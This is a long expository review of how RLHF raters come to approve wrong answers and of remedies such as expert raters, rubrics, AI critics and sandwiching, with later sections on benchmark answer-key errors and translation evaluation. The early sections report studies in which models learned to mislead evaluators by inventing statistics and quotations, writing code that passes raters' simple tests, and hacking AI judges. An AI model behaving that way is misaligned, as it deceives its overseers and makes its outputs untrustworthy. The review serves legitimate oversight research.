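# Expert raters, detailed rubrics and AI critics as remedies for misled human evaluators

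## How human ratings come to reward answers that only look right

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on people's judgements of their answers. A language model first learns to continue text, and with only that training it makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model without further training. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplies the right name and then runs on about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. RLHF and related methods train such a model to answer the question and stop.

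The procedure starts with raters, people whom a developer pays or asks to judge the model's answers. Often a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that seems better. The developer then trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score r, and training usually fits these scores by assuming that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy, the model being trained, to produce high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model replaces the raters at this stage because the policy writes far more answers during training than people could read.

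In this process, information about whether an answer is right comes only from the raters. Suppose a model supports a wrong answer with an invented statistic, and a rater without time to check the number approves the answer. The reward model then learns to score answers with confident statistics highly, and the policy learns to supply them, even if nobody intended this. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score a model trains on without improving what the score was meant to measure. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) attribute the problem to the gap between what is good and what people evaluate positively. They cite a study of machine-written summaries in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time.

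### Approval, correctness and agreement

Approval is a rater's verdict that an answer is correct or good. Correctness is whether the answer is right by the best standard available, which may be an answer key, a full set of software tests, or the judgment of specialists working without a time limit. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approve.

Let p be the model's accuracy, f the false positive rate, and s the share of right answers that raters approve. Out of all the model's answers, raters approve a share f(1 − p) that is wrong and a share sp that is right. The share of approved answers that are wrong is therefore

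f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + sp)

If a model is right half the time (p = 0.5), and raters approve 80% of its right answers (s = 0.8) and 40% of its wrong ones (f = 0.4), then wrong answers make up 0.20 / 0.60, or 33%, of what the raters approve. If f rises to 0.7, that share rises to 0.35 / 0.75, or 47%, and total approval rises from 60% to 75%. A developer who tracks only approval would conclude that the model had improved by 15 percentage points, though its accuracy had not changed.

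The share of errors removed is a common measure for comparing different kinds of remedies. It equals errors before minus errors after, divided by errors before. A remedy that lowers f from 0.7 to 0.4 removes 43% of the false positives. The share of wrong answers among the approved ones falls proportionally less, from 47% to 33%, because the total number of approved answers also falls.

Many labelling projects report how often raters agree, because measuring agreement requires no answer key. But two raters who skip the same check can agree and both be wrong. Adding raters helps only if their mistakes tend to cancel out, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and skewed in one direction. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped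 for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much a majority can depend on which raters are included, but not which majority was right, since harmfulness has no answer key.

### What Wen and colleagues measured

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that most later work cites on this problem. The experiment tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people when no one steers the model towards deceit. The paper calls this outcome "U-Sophistry", with U for "unintended", to distinguish it from earlier experiments in which researchers had prompted or trained models to mislead on purpose.

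Wen and colleagues used two tasks that already had trustworthy answers. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In Wen's version, the model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Panels of three to five readers without time limits had settled which answer was right. APPS is a collection of programming problems, each with about 34 unit tests, which are automatic checks that run a program on a given input and compare its output with the expected one. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

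Wen and colleagues used small policies of about seven billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. On the reading task they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' replies. For programming they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, their raters had judged programs mostly by running simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average, so as a substitute they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests.

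The raters were 35 experienced readers from the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. Wen and colleagues had initially hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, but dismissed those who did badly or carelessly in a trial round. Readers had three minutes per item and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own inputs. Raters were paid more for accurate verdicts. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading item and $1.50 for a wrong one, and on a program they earned from $1 for a confident mistake to $9 for a confident correct verdict. Raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and no rater saw the same question twice.

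| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest unit tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase of about 24 points on reading and 18 on programming. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than random guessing on a question with two options, partly because the scoring rule counted "not sure" as disapproval.

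Raters used the full three minutes on reading items both before and after RLHF, and on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lazy rating does not explain the change. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the readers under the two reward models and for 90% of the programmers, so the change did not come from a few gullible people either. However, there were only ten programmers, and the result for them is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

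The raters' written reasons suggest what the models had learned. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical before RLHF and looked like real quotations and statistics afterwards. One invented passage about the economics of open-access publishing included figures in billions of dollars, which the rater gave as the reason for agreeing. The earlier model also tended to argue for one answer and then choose another, and RLHF removed much of this inconsistency without making the answers more accurate.

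On programming tasks, wrong programs from the earlier model usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the later model could pass all three to five. In one pair, the rater recognized the earlier program as wrong but missed the later one, even though the earlier program passed 58.3% of the full APPS tests and the later one only 26.8%. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters stopped trying to read them and relied on tests. They also contained fewer of the careless errors that raters look for first, such as a reference past the end of a list.

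In the programming results, too, raters' verdicts matched one another more closely than they matched the programs' correctness, presumably because the raters all tried the same sort of simple input. Two raters' verdicts on the same programs correlated at 0.63, while a rater's verdict and the full set of tests correlated at 0.49. The two-test reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, so it predicted them almost as well as a second rater would have.

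As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, using the answer key on QuALITY and all the unit tests on APPS. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate went up far less than before. The trained reading model often argued badly for right answers, because only the answer was rewarded, and raters chose "not sure". The flawed reward, rather than the training method itself, therefore caused most of the misleading behavior.

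### How far to trust the result

One limit of the study by Wen and colleagues is that raters had only three minutes, enough to skim a 5,000-token passage but not to read it. Such a passage runs to more than 3,500 words, which takes an ordinary reader about a quarter of an hour. Wen and colleagues reply, fairly, that much real feedback comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute. But they varied neither the time nor the skill of their raters, so their results don't show how a specialist with plenty of time would have done.

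Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raised a more damaging objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* after examining the original code. During training on QuALITY, the code cut every passage to its first few hundred tokens. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. If the policy lacks the information to find the right answer and the reward model lacks the information to recognise it, training can improve little besides persuasiveness. When they reran the original set-up, the policy ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time.

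Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages for both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and revised the prompts. Under the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original study, it had stayed at about 50%. The missing text cannot explain the whole reversal, because when they cut the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They tested only one of the three settings and used no human raters, so they have no false positive rate to compare with Wen's.

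Wen's side replied, according to Chandna and colleagues, that information was limited by design because real raters cannot check long documents either. This partly justifies withholding the passage from the reward model, since a rater with three minutes can check only part of it. It does not explain why the policy should be unable to read the passage. The control run does not resolve this, because it replaced a reward that had no access to the passage with one based on the answer key. The QuALITY figures are best read as an upper estimate, because they come from a case where the model could hardly avoid errors and the grader could hardly detect them.

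The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may by itself have encouraged dense code. But the reward carried real information about correctness, though too little, and the control differed only in using all the tests. The main weakness is that training used no human ratings. The experiment shows that a policy optimised to satisfy an imitation of the raters' habits then misled the raters themselves.

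Nobody appears to have repeated the human half of the study on a model close to the size of today's leading ones. The closest study is *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* by Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), which looked at image descriptions. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions about pictures, rewarding it only for matching the reference answer. Accuracy on their test set rose from 61% to 77%. They then collected false statements from picture descriptions the model wrote before and after training, and showed them to ten people who did not know the source. People caught 70% of the errors from before training and 60% of those from after, so the false positive rate rose from 30% to 40%. With a hundred errors from each version of the model, that difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so the result is only suggestive.

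If the effect is real, it has a different cause from Wen's, because this reward tracked correctness and the model was not rewarded for persuading anyone. A model that learns to avoid mistakes probably eliminates the obvious ones first and keeps the subtle ones. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which used language models as checkers, supports this reading. When a stronger model wrote the answers, its solutions contained fewer surface errors such as self-contradictions, and the checkers caught its mistakes less often. The practical effect also differs from Wen's. With Pang's figures in the formula and s assumed to be 0.8, the share of wrong answers among approved ones falls from about 20% to 13%, because the gain in accuracy more than offsets the harder errors. This is only an illustration, since the accuracy and detection figures come from different tasks. Pang and colleagues also tried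 a heavier penalty for mistakes on questions that people find hard to check. Detection then rose to 77%, and accuracy was slightly higher still.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found Wen's pattern with AI judges in place of people. Qwen3 models answered grade-school maths problems, judged their own answers without an answer key, and trained on the verdicts. For the four-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Models that had played no part in the training were also misled by the new errors. Llama's false positive rate on them rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. A panel that accepted an answer only if models from three families all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong ones. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key instead, the inflation disappeared.

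Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the models answer without written reasoning. Approval can exceed accuracy, p, by at most 1 − p, so the gap must be small for a model that is mostly right. When the models were allowed to write out their reasoning, their accuracy before training was 76 to 88% and the gap shrank to between 9 and 13 points. The risk of inflated approval is therefore greatest on tasks that a model still mostly fails. For a stronger model, those are harder tasks, which raters also need more help to judge.

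Larger models do not necessarily make the problem worse. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, FAR.AI trained models of 1 to 405 billion parameters using a lie detector that flags deceptive responses. When the detector caught 99% of these responses, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was reliable for detectors that caught at least 80%, and noisier below that. The figures do not carry over to honest mistakes or human raters, because the study measured deception and used a machine detector. But they suggest that the quality of the checking matters at least as much as the size of the model.

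### Three remedies and a way to test them

Developers can hire raters who know the subject, so fewer wrong answers look plausible to them. They can replace the single verdict with a rubric, a list of weighted written criteria that a rater or another language model checks one at a time. Some developers now use the resulting score directly as a training reward. Developers can also give the rater a critic model, which comments on possible flaws, as OpenAI's CriticGPT does for code.

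Expert raters, detailed rubrics and AI critics all aim to lower f, and they can also change s. A rater who rejects every answer has a false positive rate of zero but is useless. Critics in particular risk making raters reject too much. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) observes that a model that only points out flaws corrects ratings in one direction. If it hallucinates a flaw, the rater may reject a good answer. Raters may also rely too much on the assistant, following it when it is wrong and judging worse than they would have alone.

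To find out whether an aid works, researchers need to know what a well-informed rater would have decided. The "sandwiching" design, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, gives them a way to learn this. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of laypeople and specialists. In the version that Bowman and colleagues (2022) describe in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, non-specialists use the aid to try to get reliable work out of the model without specialists' help. Specialists take part only at the end, when they compare the result with what their own careful supervision would have produced. If the assisted non-specialists come close to the specialists, the aid has made up for the missing knowledge.

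In a first experiment, non-specialists working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. This is weaker evidence for assistance methods than it seems, because a person may gain just as much by asking a strong model for its opinion. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used that simpler approach as the baseline in two studies with human judges, and more elaborate assistance showed no overall advantage over it. A fair test of a critic or a rubric should therefore include a group that only consults a good model.

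### Fixed answers and answers shaped by the grader

In the full sandwiching design, non-specialists try to improve the model through training, and specialists examine the result. Bowman and colleagues left out the training, as do most measurements of the three remedies. Researchers collect answers, have people judge them with and without help, and compare the error rates. The answers come from a model that has had no chance to adapt to the improved judging.

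The false positive rate depends on both the graders and the answers, so it changes when the answers do. Training rewards wrong answers that the grader accepts, so they become more common, while those the grader catches become rarer. The remaining errors are increasingly the kind that this grader misses. If a remedy removes half of the false positives on a fixed set of answers, training will push the policy towards the errors that the remedy still misses.

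The harm from rating mistakes depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic graders and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and a model still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A policy cannot learn to trigger the first kind of error. Judging by what Wen's raters wrote, human errors are mostly of the second kind, because raters trust figures they cannot check and test programs on small inputs.

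Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the same graders before and after training a policy against them. The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, working on school maths. The graders were larger language models that saw the problem and the solution but not the answer key. Wang set each grader's threshold at the start so that it accepted 80% of right answers, then trained the policy against it for at least 150 steps. If we treat the weakest grader as the baseline and each of the others as a "remedy", we can calculate the share of false positives each remedy removes before and after training.

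| Grader | False positive rate, fixed answers | False positive rate, after training | Share removed, fixed answers | Share removed, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.449 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.282 | 0.76 | 37% | 23% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.268 | 0.89 | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.265 | 0.86 | 41% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.161 | 0.47 | 64% | 53% |

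Every improvement shrank during training, but by very different amounts. The three middle graders performed about equally on fixed answers, yet after training one kept well over half of its advantage and another kept only a quarter. The best grader kept most of its lead, which fits Wang's broader finding that graders who were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less. Its false positive rate still roughly tripled.

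These policies are tiny, and Wang trained them without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point, which probably made the graders' decline steeper than it would be in a commercial training run. The graders were also machines. Repeating the experiment with people would be expensive because it would need fresh ratings, with and without the remedy, on answers from a policy trained against each kind of rating.

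One change to the grading did work in Zhou's experiments. Making the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer brought the false positive rate down to 1.2%, whereas telling it to recompute the solution while it looked at the candidate answer left the rate at 72%. When Zhou used the first procedure as the training reward, the rate stayed at zero. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently, so the protection depends on how well the judge can solve the problem itself. Its accuracy was above 90% on these school exercises, but a rater without specialist knowledge lacks that ability on a hard question.

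## Specialists and non-specialists answering and checking hard questions

A rater who cannot solve a problem has to judge an answer by how it looks, so the value of an expert rater depends partly on how much more often specialists can solve the problem than non-specialists. The best-known measurement comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. Developers mostly use it to test language models, but the researchers also wanted questions whose answers a capable non-specialist could not check, for experiments like sandwiching.

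People who held or were working towards a doctorate wrote the questions in their own fields. Two other specialists in that field answered each question, and the writer could revise it after the first specialist commented. Three non-specialists, who were specialists in other fields, then tried it. They had no time limit, spent over half an hour per question on average, and could search the whole web but not ask AI assistants. Everyone who answered earned bonuses for right answers, and writers earned bonuses when specialists answered correctly and non-specialists did not.

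According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, specialists answered 65% of the questions correctly and non-specialists 34%. Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, which implies that specialists knew 53% of the answers and non-specialists 12%. Subject knowledge cut the error rate by 47%, from 66% to 35%. But the question writers' bonuses favored questions that would separate the two groups, so on ordinary science questions, half an hour of searching would probably help non-specialists close more of the gap.

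Discounting mistakes that specialists recognized afterwards raises their accuracy to 74%, so about a quarter of their errors may have been slips rather than gaps in knowledge. This adjustment is slightly suspect, because reading the official answer may have persuaded some specialists to concede without showing them a real mistake.

GPQA measured how well people answer questions, while RLHF raters judge answers a model has already written. To connect the two, suppose a rater solves the question alone and approves the model's answer only if it matches. With accuracy a, the rater approves a share s = a of the right answers. If the rater's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, the false positive rate is f = (1 − a)/3, which is 22% for non-specialists and 12% for specialists. If the model is right half the time, 39% of the answers non-specialists approve would be wrong, compared with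 15% for specialists. Real mistakes cluster on tempting options, so both false positive rates would be higher in practice.

Models have since overtaken the specialists. OpenAI puts the expert baseline at 70% and reports that GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95% on the Diamond subset, which contains questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists missed. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. If a rater with 70% accuracy checked a model with 92% accuracy by rejecting every answer that differed from the rater's own, about four in five of the rejected answers would be right. Such a rater would have to find the flaw in the model's reasoning, because a different answer would no longer be good evidence that the model was wrong.

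### Errors in the specialists' own answers

Specialists also write the answer keys used to mark other people's judgments right or wrong. The best-studied case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from academics and other specialists. Contributors competed for a prize pool, and reviewers with graduate-level training checked the submissions, but they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The organizers also ran a bug bounty, which ended in March 2025, and removed the errors that people had correctly reported (Scale AI, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

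Many errors remained when FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam later that year. The audit combined human review with AI analysis. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers or showed them to be misleading. That figure applies only to chemistry and biology. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

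Phan and colleagues replied with their own estimate that experts disputed 15.4% of the answers in the exam as a whole. On a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, where several reviewers examined each question, the rate was 18%. It rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when they counted every question to which even one reviewer objected. They argued that a single reviewer can miss an old paper or a basic concept that settles the matter, and that some questions draw on contributors' laboratory experience, which a literature search cannot confirm. They also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they keep correcting.

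The drop from 25% to 18% means that others, after checking, accepted more than a quarter of the questions to which one specialist had objected. Specialists checking one another sometimes reject sound questions as well as accept flawed ones. Even by the organizers' figure, though, almost one answer in five in these fields was still in dispute after expert writing, expert review and a public search for mistakes.

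The selection process favored questions with wrong answer keys, so the auditors' findings do not mean that specialists get a fifth of their own subject wrong. The organizers accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose writers make a mistake in 5% of their questions and models solve 80% of the sound ones. The share of accepted questions with a wrong key is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21%. A modest error rate among the writers could therefore produce most of the errors the auditors found. The same thing can happen whenever a developer sends specialists only the cases in which a model and a reference answer disagree.

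In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba re-examined all 2,500 questions in the exam. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its written solution, several models attempted the question eight times each, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the necessary knowledge. Some of the corrected questions needed repairs only to the written solution, not the answer. About half of the 1,832 corrected or uncertain questions had valid answers, so roughly a third of the whole exam had an answer that was wrong or that the experts could not confirm.

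The split between wrong and unconfirmed answers varied by field. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, reviewers could usually decide, and they judged 37% and 38% of the answers in this group to be wrong, respectively. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not decide on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers.

Models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on items where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or its answer. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. This suggests many corrections were right, but it is not independent evidence, because the experts had used models' answers to help decide what to correct.

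One of the corrections shows how specialists can disagree without either side being ignorant. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The contributor had answered that it would be below 1, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. This was true of the hardware, but Zhai's experts changed the answer to exactly 1 because the question was about the algorithm.

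GPQA's Diamond subset probably has far fewer wrong answer keys than the exam. If a model scores 95%, at most about 5% of the keys can be wrong, unless models have memorized them. Both projects used specialists as checkers, but GPQA's checkers had to answer each question themselves, while the exam's reviewers had little time and were shown a proposed answer. This resembles Zhou's finding that an AI judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. The model filter also contributed to the exam's errors, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the checking procedure mattered.

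### Judgments on which specialists add little

Specialist knowledge makes less difference when any careful reader can apply the criterion. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which raters from the recruitment site Prolific judged whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. For each comment, they answered yes or no to whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A domain expert then judged 120 of the comments without seeing the raters' answers.

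The expert agreed with the majority on 88% of the comments, compared with the 57% expected if two people had labelled at random with the same shares of positive and negative labels. Agreement was 96% on the 81 comments where the raters were unanimous and 72% on the 39 where they were split. Individual raters agreed with the expert 85% of the time on average. If we treat the expert as correct, taking a majority removed about a quarter of an individual rater's errors, and hiring the expert would have changed only 12% of the majority's labels.

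Treating the expert as correct is a strong assumption, since hostility has no answer key and a second expert might have sided with the majority. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, recruited more than one specialist per task, so they could check whether specialists agreed. Five political scientists with doctorates classified texts from two studies in their own areas, one on climate change as a security issue and one on fiscal policy. The three authors, all doctoral students in political science or public policy, and paid crowd workers also classified the texts. The texts from each study were the ten on which language models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

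| Pairs of raters | Agreement on the clearest texts | Agreement on the most contested texts |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Two doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Two crowd workers | 60% | 66% |
| A specialist and a doctoral student | 90% | 56% |
| A specialist and a crowd worker | 68% | 66% |

On clear texts, the doctoral students agreed with the specialists almost as often as the specialists agreed with one another, while the crowd workers did so far less often. On contested texts, specialists agreed with each other no more than the students did. Specialization seems to have added nothing here beyond care and general training in politics. Each column covers only twenty texts, so small differences mean little, but the gap between crowd workers and the other groups on clear texts is large.

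### Which part of expertise does the work

Specialists usually also take more time, earn more, have passed a selection process and understand the instructions better, so the effect of their expertise is hard to isolate. Comparisons of crowd workers with professional translators have the same problem. The studies above separate these factors to different degrees.

| Comparison | Main difference | Other differences |
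|---|---|---|
| GPQA: specialists and people from other fields | Subject knowledge | Few between the people, but writers earned more for questions that divided them |
| Humanity's Last Exam: first reviewers and later auditors | Time and method of checking | Auditors were looking for errors and had AI tools |
| Hate speech: one expert and the raters | Subject knowledge | One verdict against a majority; the raters had passed a screening |
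| Political texts: specialists and doctoral students | Subject knowledge | The students had prepared the instructions |
| Political texts: doctoral students and crowd workers | Training in the field | Attention, motivation, selection and familiarity with the instructions |

GPQA gives the clearest evidence that knowledge matters, because its non-specialists had comparable education, ample time and a financial incentive to succeed. After half an hour with a search engine, they scored only nine points above guessing. Humanity's Last Exam suggests that specialists also need enough time, since qualified reviewers with little time let many wrong answers through. Nobody has recorded how many wrong answers those reviewers caught, so we cannot calculate their false positive rate. None of these projects tested the effect of time directly by giving the same specialists five minutes on some questions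 and an hour on others.

Nakamura and colleagues looked for the same components among 165 crowd workers. Those with more political knowledge, more education or a habit of following the news agreed with the doctoral students more, by five or six percentage points. These differences were no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for each worker's task. Workers who spent more time did not agree more either, though the survey recorded only each person's total time. With about eleven workers per task, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

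None of the studies varied pay while keeping the people and the task the same. Bonuses for accuracy, even combined with a trial round, are not enough to make evaluators reliable, because Wen's programmers had both and still approved many wrong programs from the model before RLHF.

Rater selection can be hard to assess. Hakimi and colleagues kept six of their eight raters. They excluded one for failing attention checks, which is evidence of careless reading, and the other for agreeing too little with the rest. Excluding a rater for low agreement raises measured agreement whether or not that rater was wrong.

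Better instructions may account for some of what looks like expertise. In a pilot for the hate speech study, ten raters judged only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the two-question form, agreement was between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale, but Hakimi and colleagues had also recruited and screened new raters. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three doctoral students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. It probably helped that the students were classifying the same texts a second time, under rules from their own project.

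The crowd workers provide a fairer test because they were randomly assigned to one version of the instructions. Two workers disagreed about a text 42% of the time with the original instructions and 29% of the time with the clearer ones. Their agreement with the doctoral students rose only from 60% to 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 10 workers in one group and 12 in the other.

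## Crowd workers, professional translators and marked errors in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have tried expert raters, a detailed error scheme and AI-marked errors, often on the same texts, which makes it easier to tell what each contributes. The field depends on human raters because a sentence can have many good translations, with no single correct version to score against. Much of the evidence comes from WMT, an annual conference that runs a public competition called the shared task, in which systems translate texts they have not seen before and people rate the results.

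In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings for translations from the 2020 competition. They used 1,418 short segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Each segment came in ten versions, two or three by people and the rest by machines. Crowd workers scored each version from 0 to 6, as did six professional translators. Six other professionals instead used an error scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM).

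### How MQM turns errors into a score

An MQM rater compares the translation with the source text and highlights each error, up to five per segment. The rater then assigns each one a category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and a severity. A major error may mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but does not change the meaning. In Freitag's version, a major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyze gets 25. The segment's score is the sum of its penalties, averaged over raters, so 0 is perfect. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best mix of stable rankings and clear differences between systems, rather than deriving it from the harm that errors do to readers.

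*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how MQM penalties add up. A system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben". The German verb means to put something in, not to go in. An MQM rater could mark "eingegeben" as a major mistranslation (5 points) and the lower-case "ich" as a minor spelling error (1 point), for a total of 6. But the wrong verb also led to the wrong auxiliary, "habe" instead of "bin". If the rater marks that separately, the total rises to 7 or 11, depending on whether it is marked as minor or major, although both errors come from a single wrong choice of verb.

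### Separating expertise from the error scheme

The table shows how many pairs of versions each set of ratings put in the opposite order from MQM. Random scores would reverse about half the pairs.

| Ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's official scores | 16 of 45 pairs | 18 of 36 pairs |
| Crowd workers, plain scores | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Professionals, plain scores | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

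MQM ratings and plain scores from professionals both ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs. WMT's official raters had ranked a human translation last among the nine Chinese-to-English versions. They were crowd workers who compared each version with another human translation instead of the Chinese source. Freitag's own crowd workers did well on German, though their scores covered a narrow range, with 0.46 points between the best and worst versions, compared with 1.84 for the professionals. On Chinese to English, they ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh.

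Crowd workers and professionals used the same scale on the same segments, so most of the difference between them probably comes from expertise. Replacing the crowd workers with professionals cut the number of reversed pairs from 22 to 1. The professionals had some advantage because Freitag and colleagues averaged three of their ratings per segment but used only one from the crowd. However, each version's score is an average over more than a thousand segments, so random noise cannot explain much of the difference. A bigger concern is that the MQM ratings used as the standard also came from professional translators, who may share preferences that other readers don't.

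Expertise also helped raters recognize good work that looked unusual. One of the German versions was a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. WMT's official raters ranked it last of ten and the crowd ranked it fifth. The professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, whether or not they used the error scheme. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate. Raters who lack expertise can therefore underrate right answers as well as overrate wrong ones.

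When professionals did the rating, the MQM error scheme hardly changed the ranking. Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM separates close competitors better, and point to two Chinese-to-English systems that were only 0.04 points apart on the plain scale. But the two scales have different lengths. As a share of the distance between the best and worst versions, the gap was about 9% with plain scores and 12% with MQM. MQM is more clearly useful for diagnosis, since it showed developers that mistranslated words and phrases caused most of the major errors.

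The two methods agreed much less on individual segments, with a correlation of about 0.5. Such differences cancel out over a thousand segments, so they have little effect on system rankings. They matter more in RLHF, because a reward model is trained on judgments of single answers.

Professionals also differed in strictness. For Chinese-to-English translation, the most lenient MQM rater gave an average penalty of 3.5 and the strictest 6.3, while the averages for the machine systems all fell between 5.0 and 5.9. The ranking was still usable because each rater scored all ten versions of the same documents. If different raters had scored different systems, differences in strictness could have changed the ranking.

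Almost all the automatic metrics (programs that score translations) in the 2020 competition agreed more closely with MQM than WMT's official human ratings did, so a developer would have got a better ranking from software than from those raters.

### Marking errors without naming them

MQM is expensive because raters must learn the categories, and those who know them earn about twice as much as other translators. Kocmi and colleagues proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA) as a cheaper scheme without the categories. Raters mark each error as major or minor. With their marks still in view, they then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 (the burrata sentence got 70).

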